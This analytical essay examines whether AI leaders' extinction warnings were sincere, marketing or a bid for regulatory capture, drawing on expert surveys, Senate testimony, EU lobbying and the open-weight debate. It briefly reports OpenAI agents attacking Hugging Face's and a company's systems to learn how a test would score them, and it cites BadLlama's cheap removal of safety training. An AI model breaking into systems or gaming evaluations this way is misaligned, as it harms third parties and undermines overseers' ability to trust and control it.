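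Kayser-Bril also makes too much of the pause letter. He points out that the executives who called for a moratorium did not observe one, and suspects that they had another objective. But the Los Angeles Times noted that executives from the major AI companies had not backed the letter. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

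### The objection to the remedies

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan made a different argument on the day of the statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they accept that the new systems might have raised the chance that some future AI goes rogue, but they object to who would gain from the response. They warn against people who want to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". In their view, the greatest dangers of past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used that control to gather power and wealth. They argue that the industry leaders who signed were in the best position to do this, and that the regulations those leaders were asking for would "further cement their power".

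This argument works even if every signatory was sincere, because a chief executive who fears rogue machines may still recommend rules that leave his company in charge of them. It would also hold if the danger were proven real, because a real danger can have a bad remedy. Its weakness is that the 22-word statement contains no remedy, so the criticism applies to proposals some executives had made elsewhere, such as the agency Altman had recommended to the Senate. Most of the academic signatories had made no such proposal.

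Lazar and colleagues also put a dilemma to the signatories. If the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If they thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. Many people who worry about extinction hold neither view. They think the danger is probably some years away, are unsure how many, and want to start early because research and treaties take time. They could sign the statement without contradicting themselves, but the dilemma remains awkward for any chief executive who says the danger is close and keeps building.

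### Does danger sell?

Everyone who makes the sales-pitch charge assumes that a warning attracts customers. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested a version of this idea on television audiences in three experiments, published in 1996, on labels that warn of violent programmes. Wren summarises the experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. They compared the "tainted fruit" theory, that a warning puts people off because it implies the programme may harm them, with the "forbidden fruit" theory, that it attracts them because it challenges their freedom to watch.

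The results favoured the forbidden-fruit explanation. In the first experiment, warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from an authority, the US Surgeon General. In the second, the attraction was particularly strong among people high in reactance, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom to choose. In the third, the researchers compared a label that only described the contents ("this film contains some violence") with one that added "viewer discretion is advised". The added advice made the programme more attractive.

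Age also seems to matter. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) cites an earlier overview in which high age ratings and content warnings attracted children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 but may put off younger children.

The experiments show that warnings do not always frighten customers away, so a seller might have reason to issue one. They give little further support to the charge that the extinction statement was a sales pitch. A viewer who defies a warning label risks only an unpleasant evening, while a bank buying an AI system has to consider the system's price and accuracy and its own legal liability, and usually needs several people to agree. An investor is not consuming the forbidden product and wants to know whether it will make money. The extinction statement also stated a risk without advising customers against buying or giving them any other advice,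 so it resembled the plain label in the third experiment, the less attractive of the two.

The charge relies on a process unrelated to reactance, in which buyers infer that a system capable of destroying humanity must also be good at office work. A direct test would be to show business buyers the same description of a model with and without a warning about catastrophe, and compare what they would pay. CIO Dive reported that businesses were already rushing to adopt AI in May 2023, and that large companies' share prices rose when they announced AI projects. The warnings evidently did not stop the rush, but investors who rewarded AI announcements did not need talk of extinction to get excited. Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned of existential risk, later gave more direct evidence of how investors respond to such warnings.

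### Executives who play the danger down

If warnings of extinction were good advertising, other companies that sell AI should have used them too, but many of their leaders have dismissed such fears. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans at all kinds of tasks. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, because his company's chips train most large models. He told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave.

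The comparison weakens the general claim that selling AI gives a company reason to predict doom, but it does less to clear OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon were already household names, while a young company had to explain why investors should give it billions of dollars and could offer its carefulness as a reason. Microsoft also took both positions, since its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement while Nadella dismissed the subject.

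People who play down the risk can also be self-interested. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

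Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest case for sincerity on 15 October 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the sales-pitch, distraction and capture charges all "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Surveys and dated documents can test the first two arguments, but the third depends on what a company would consider a clever plan, and outsiders can mostly only guess at that. Alexander also has a stake in the subject, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites.

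Alexander's evidence on Amodei is the most persuasive. In a 62-page record dated 27 October 2013, Amodei discusses strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on superintelligence, and others interested in AI safety. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Alexander says Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He also said he feared an arms race in which competing laboratories neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate.

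In the same year, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley remembered that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is better evidence of sincerity than any public statement because no customers were present, but it rests on one participant's memory of events years earlier.

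Altman's record is more mixed. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding and with no AI model to advertise, he wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By June he was helping to set up OpenAI, and he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In a November 2023 interview, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it named was upheaval in the job market.

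Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" earlier therefore does not fit Altman well. Altman toned down his warnings as his company grew and sought more money, which seems odd if talk of doom sold AI. A critic could reply that the warnings had helped a small laboratory attract worried researchers and donors in 2015, and that it needed such warnings less once it had a famous product. Altman may also have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop.

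Musk must already have been warning about AI in 2014, since Zuckerberg would otherwise have had no reason to quiet him. That was before OpenAI and nine years before xAI, so his belief can't have originated in a wish to boost xAI's sales. The early date does not explain why he announced a competitor to ChatGPT within weeks of signing the pause letter.

These early statements are better evidence that the speakers were sincere than that their warnings were right. No system like GPT-4 existed in 2013, so Amodei must have formed his view from arguments about what future machines might do. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but his original belief also did not come from secret knowledge gained inside an AI company. Anyone who trusts the warnings because AI leaders "have seen what is in the laboratory" needs evidence from there.

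People who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies and to fear AI. Their belief in the product and their belief in the danger can come from the same assumption about how capable AI will become, and if that assumption is wrong, they are sincerely mistaken about both.

### Warnings from outside the companies

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, saying he wanted to be free to speak about the potential harm of systems like those he had helped design. He later cited his departure in reply to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had called the fear of extinction a tool of big technology companies. Alexander says Hinton quit to raise awareness of existential danger. The Los Angeles Times quoted him on a more ordinary fear from the same period, that it was hard to stop "the bad actors from using it for bad things". Hinton has since put the chance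 of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 50%, according to Alexander.

Alexander adds that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This was true of Hinton only after he resigned. He was 75, so he gave up less by leaving than a researcher in mid-career would have. But he gained no obvious commercial advantage from leaving, and he was saying publicly that his life's work might have been a mistake.

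Bengio, who worked at a university, began campaigning publicly the same year. He told Wong that AI had become so capable that it risked causing a world-ending catastrophe, either by acting on its own or through people using it. "If it's an existential risk, we may have one chance, and that's it," he said. Bengio attributed his alarm to the capability of current systems, so it is more informative about AI than a belief formed before those systems existed.

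Alexander also lists people who left AI companies. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

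Kokotajlo's possible sacrifice is a strong sign of his sincerity. It is harder to know how many colleagues looked at the same evidence and stayed because they were not alarmed, since people rarely announce that they are keeping their jobs. Although they could probably earn far more in industry, former employees who run non-profits devoted to AI danger also depend on donors who share their concern.

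The same problem affects a series of interviews from September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes the interviews, which the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure absurdly high. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory paid her. Palisade acknowledged that the group was not representative. It had approached people through its own contacts, and safety team members were over-represented.

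### What thousands of researchers answered

A large survey can reduce the risk of quoting only alarmed experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports the results of the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

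The central question was how likely respondents thought AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The exact wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a smaller study that adapted the question. A world in which everyone survives but machines permanently control everything would count, so a newspaper misreports the result if it calls it the chance that AI kills everyone.

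The median answer was 10%. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% in the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. In the new round, AI Impacts divided respondents among three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered one version, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Alexander's statement that over half saw at least a 10% chance is therefore accurate. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

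The low response rate could have biased the result. Suppose that only 30% of all AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that the survey goes to a representative 1,000. If 17% of the 300 worried researchers reply, and 7% of the other 700, the survey receives 51 worried replies and 49 others, which matches both the 10% response rate and the 51% result. So if worried researchers were about two and a half times as likely to reply, the true share would be 30%.

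Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives reasons to doubt such a large difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that the group paid respondents, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the subject, which limits how many could have been safety campaigners. But Grace is defending her own work, and these checks come from 2023, when 15% of those invited took part. The response rate then fell while the median doubled, so the same checks on the new data would help.

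The Harvard study illustrates how strong selection can be when organisers do not control it. The study put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI's existential risk. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among researchers in 2023.

The survey bears on the sales-pitch charge because, as Alexander says, most respondents were academics with no AI company to promote. Even if the true share were 30%, thousands of researchers outside the companies would regard a catastrophe as a serious possibility, so people selling AI are not the only ones who see the danger. The survey lacks the comparison with company staff needed to support Alexander's stronger claim, that outsiders are "just as concerned". AI Impacts believes that its sample under-represents staff of frontier companies because those companies now publish less at the conferences it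 draws on.

The survey is much weaker as evidence about the danger itself. Respondents' estimates of when AI will replace people depend heavily on the wording. They gave even odds that machines would perform every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098, although the two events sound almost identical. Answers about extinction varied less between versions of the question, but stable answers can still be wrong, and there are no past extinctions to check them against. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She thinks the answers are still useful because they disprove the comforting belief that nobody working in AI is worried.

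Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* also reports that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is too sweeping, since most respondents agree that the risk is above zero, but it is fair to say that a median of 10% does not represent a consensus. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar spread in 2026 when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%, that others thought the evidence very weak, and that a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

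*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports higher probabilities for nearer dangers, but with a lower threshold for catastrophe. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical safeguards, only five risks exceeded 10%. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a severe hurricane can cause that much damage. The result supports warnings of catastrophe in this broad sense but provides little evidence about extinction.

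Support for slowing or stopping AI development may have grown since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two thirds were academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

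Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second think that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. The first group is also more eager to build AGI soon.

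Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves research and that chief executives exaggerate it, but the public argument between "hype" and "real risk" tends to leave out this position.

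The survey also allows the comparison between insiders and outsiders that Alexander's argument depends on, although fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry. Those respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, with average ratings of 3.57 and 3.27. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, one might expect people in industry to be more alarmed than academics. But ordinary engineers may think differently from the executives who give the warnings.

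Field stresses that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the argument that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such ideas better should come first. But worry could instead lead to knowledge, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship to which Field belonged, and they knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods.

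The disagreement over switching systems off is more useful than the probabilities because tests and incidents can provide evidence about it. About 35% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, but the safety researchers almost unanimously disagreed. In July 2026, after the survey, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test would score them. The attack is evidence against the belief that AI systems remain simple tools that do only what their users want. It does not show whether people could switch off a much more capable system that was trying to stop them.

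## OpenAI's call for licences and the defence of open models

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Sam Altman told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee what he wanted the government to do about the dangers of AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus testified alongside him. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded AI companies and had signed the pause letter. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

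Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. He would also require models to pass tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape from its maker's computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

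Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, though the government would have to change it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to define. When pressed for examples, he suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He proposed different rules for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models, because he did not want to stop their work.

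Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for more powerful systems that might come on the way to AGI, not for the capabilities models had at the time. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence, just as it could have during the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in March. Altman rejected that pause at the hearing. He said OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, and that tests and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

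Altman repeated the proposal in writing five weeks later. In *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for the most capable future models, and compared this with the licences that governments require in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. But he listed as open questions how to define those models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms with unnecessary rules, so nobody could yet check whom his intended exemption would protect.

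### The capture charge at the hearing itself

Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman replied that the United States might slow its own industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. He also warned that the rules might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. Marcus added the danger of regulatory capture, in which lawmakers would appear to act while the rules merely kept out "the little players". He also said that he agreed with everything Altman had said, and later told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

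Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because he thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. This would avoid one problem with licences, since a small developer would owe nothing unless its product harmed someone. But lawsuits are a poor protection against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that AI companies would easily outmanoeuvre an agency without its own scientists.

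One of Altman's answers supports his critics' case more than the licensing proposal does. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman replied that only a small number would be able to build models at the leading edge, and that this had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. He added that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. But an agency that finds fewer companies easier to supervise has a reason to keep the number low, even if nobody has bribed or misled it.

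Altman also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough to pay for health insurance. A licensing law would therefore not have enriched him through shares, although a chief executive can want his company to win for other reasons.

### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

The European Union was already writing a law, the AI Act. Its strictest duties, including requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight, would fall on "high-risk" systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article for Time, draws on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. They cover 2022, when lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, should count as high-risk regardless of how customers used them.

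Three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in June 2022 that they were worried about this. In September the company sent a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had also lobbied for looser duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose.

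OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. The company asked for exceptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and for permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment. It set a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material, for providers of "foundation models", which are large models that others can adapt to many purposes.

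"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI may not have caused the change, since larger companies had lobbied in the same direction. OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when someone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

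The timing weakens this criticism. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT, and the paper concerned models much less capable than those Altman later wanted to license. It is consistent to think that GPT-3 did not justify strict rules but that its successors would. The request about safety updates is also sensible, because users remain exposed to a fault while a company waits for approval to fix it. Still, Leufer's complaint fits a pattern Blumenthal had mentioned at the hearing, in which industries support regulation in general but object to each specific rule.

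The lobbying fits the charge of regulatory capture less well than it may seem. A company that wanted to keep out competitors should have welcomed heavy legal duties on all general-purpose models. OpenAI had Microsoft's money to pay for lawyers and audits, and a young European competitor did not. But OpenAI asked for lighter duties on everyone who built such models, which would have shifted more of the burden to its customers, many of them smaller companies. This request was self-interested, but it would have left the market for new models open.

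### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman next testified in Congress two years later, on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) found the lawmakers largely friendly and the discussion centred on beating China. Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow America down. Tech Brew (2025) reported that senators asked him how a licensing process like the one he had endorsed in 2023 would affect the country's position in the race. He answered that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

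Altman had already mentioned his fear of falling behind China to Welch, in the same answer as his concern for small companies. But in 2023 he had argued for licences because future models would be much more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 OpenAI was selling more powerful models, so by his own reasoning the case for licences had become stronger. He may have concluded that a licensing agency would be slow and clumsy, or that the danger from China was greater. He was also speaking to a Congress and a White House under a different party, which had much less interest in regulation.

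OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. Reuters reported on 9 September, two months after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This need not contradict the 2025 testimony, because a law can require companies to run tests and report incidents without making them wait for permission to release a model. The timing suggests that the attack had changed minds at the company, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI seeing regulation coming and wanting to help write it.

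The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is mixed. Altman asked for licences, as the charge predicts, but he also volunteered to the senators who would have written the law that small firms should be exempt. Later, with a friendlier audience and a much richer company, he argued against prior approval. Nobody building a legal barrier would have done that unless the barrier had stopped being useful. That is possible, because an American licence would not have bound Chinese developers, who were serious competitors by 2025.

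The exemption would also only have delayed the licensing rules for start-ups, which would have faced them as soon as their models became good enough to threaten OpenAI. It would have done little for Meta, a very large company that intended to publish the weights of very capable models.

OpenAI's conduct is easier to explain as ordinary corporate lobbying than as a long campaign for a cartel. The company supported strong rules while they were distant and general, but resisted rules that were close to taking effect or likely to slow it down. This pattern supports the charge that the warnings were a sales pitch more than the charge that OpenAI sought regulation to shut out competitors. It also makes Altman's 2023 request for regulation weaker evidence of his sincerity than it appeared to the senators, though it does not show that he was lying about the danger.

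### The objection from defenders of open models

In late October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Andrew Ng called proposals to license AI "massively, colossally dumb" in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. Ng had co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught machine learning to a very large online audience. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and were therefore creating fear that AI would lead to human extinction, which lobbyists could use to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. He did support rules that made technology companies more transparent.

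Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, was more specific. In a post on X addressed to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying and of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, LeCun wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe in itself. His account fits Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists, with the three chief executives as the bootleggers and his longtime colleagues Hinton and Bengio among the Baptists.

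On 31 October Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* with more than 70 signatures, including those of Ng and LeCun. The signatories admitted that people could abuse openly available models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny usually make technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. The statement is more careful than the accusations of that week, and its argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Someone who fully agreed with the extinction statement could still think that many independent researchers would find a model's dangerous flaws sooner than its owner would.

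Hinton told Ng that his own resignation from Google did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. This is a good reply to the suggestion that companies invented the fear, but it does not address Ng's other point, that lobbyists may exploit a fear that honest people hold. Ng replied that he had not meant a conspiracy, and that exaggerated fears of extinction were harmful because they discouraged students and promoted bad rules.

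Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said three kinds of risk needed attention: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and the longer-term risk of systems more capable than people. His denial is weak evidence by itself, since Google would have been one of the few companies able to obtain a licence easily, but LeCun offered no documents to support his accusation against Hassabis.

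Musk replied to Ng on X that the danger came from giant supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from a start-up in a garage. This resembles Altman's proposal, which would exempt small developers by setting a high compute threshold. But Musk's answer covers only training. Once a rich company has trained a model and published its weights, a start-up can download, change and run it at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and most of the argument over open models concerns those copies.

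### Why licences would weigh most on open-weight models

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Customers send requests and receive answers. The company can record those requests, look for signs of a cyberattack, and close a user's account. If it discovers after release that the model can help make a weapon, it can add a filter that day or withdraw the model.

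The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that run on other people's machines. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A model is also hard to recall once its weights are public. Earlier that year, Meta had offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone put the weights on the internet. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak in June 2023, a few weeks after hearing Altman's testimony.

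The agency Altman proposed would have been able to revoke licences. The developer of a closed model would then have to switch it off, while the developer of an open model would have to stop distributing it, but copies already downloaded would keep working. Because the agency could not fully undo a mistaken decision to license an open model, it would have to demand more proof of safety before release.

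Invented numbers can illustrate how much more. Suppose a closed model that proves dangerous stays in use for one month before its maker withdraws it, while copies of an open one stay in use for 36 months, until better models replace them. If the agency will accept a 3.6% chance that a closed model proves dangerous, it can accept only a 0.1% chance for an open one, because both give the same expected time in danger, 0.036 months. No test available in 2023 could establish that a model had only a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. An agency that followed this rule would therefore refuse almost every powerful open model, even if it had no wish to favour OpenAI.

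Both sides therefore argue from the fact that an open release can't be reversed. People who fear misuse conclude that caution should come first. Defenders of open models see a law that treats developers equally on paper but in practice forbids open release. They also point out that permanence is useful to customers. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and it doesn't lose its software if that company changes its prices or stops offering the product.

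### What an open model adds

Whether such strictness is justified depends on how much harm open models make possible that people could not do before. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to find out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They called the added danger "marginal risk". A demonstration that an open model can describe how to culture a pathogen does not measure it, because a library or a search engine might provide the same description. Their test has six steps:

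1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A model can write a convincing email to trick an employee into revealing a password. But criminals could already do this, and email providers block many such messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. The useful measure of risk is how many more employees give up their passwords when criminals have the model. This marginal risk is smaller still if better filters can stop the extra messages.

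Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. Studies of biological weapons, for example, often did not compare the model with ordinary internet searches. The evidence was therefore too thin to show how much risk open models added in most areas. They did find that open image generators had clearly increased one risk, by making it much easier to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers already had tools for that purpose and defenders could use the same models.

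The test is useful because it makes both sides say what they are comparing open models with. A frightening answer from a model isn't enough to prove the danger, and defenders can't dismiss it just by pointing out that the internet exists. The test also implies something defenders may dislike, that an open model can be harmful even when an equally capable closed model exists. If the closed model's safeguards make it refuse to help with an attack, the attacker could not have used it instead.

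The estimate of a model's added risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack without AI, and each of ten successive open releases adds half a percentage point. No model looks alarming next to the one before it, but by the tenth the chance is 6%, up from 1% in a world without open models. Kapoor and colleagues specify the comparison with a world without open models, but a regulator who reviews one release at a time could easily compare each model only with the previous one.

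The finding that evidence was thin also reflects the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about stronger ones. The paper's judgement about software flaws depended on what models could do at the time, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems. A new assessment of an open model with those abilities might reach a different conclusion. A lack of evidence of added risk also does not show that there is none, which matters more when nobody can undo a release. Several of the paper's co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though others were university researchers with no such connection.

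### The interests of the defenders

The people who accused OpenAI of self-interest had interests too. Ng ran a fund that built and invested in AI start-ups, many of which could save money by using open models. Hugging Face, whose co-founder Julien Chaumond signed Mozilla's statement, distributes them. Mozilla had started an AI company that year. Stability AI, which published open image generators, sent the Senate a paper in favour of open models before Altman's hearing, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. Montgomery told the senators that IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. In December 2023 IBM and Meta founded an alliance to promote open AI.

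Meta's interest was the largest. It earns its money from advertising, so unlike OpenAI it did not need to sell access to a model. By giving away Llama, it could lower the price of its competitors' main product with little harm to its own. Zuckerberg said much of this in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), explaining that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's technology the way Meta depends on Apple to reach people's phones.

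Meta's openness had limits from the start. The licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which in practice meant its biggest competitors. It also forbade using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta published the weights of later versions, including a very large one in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Zuckerberg then became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

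Meta and OpenAI have each published some models and kept others private, and neither puts openness ahead of its business. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, and kept its weights private. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to open models. OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019.

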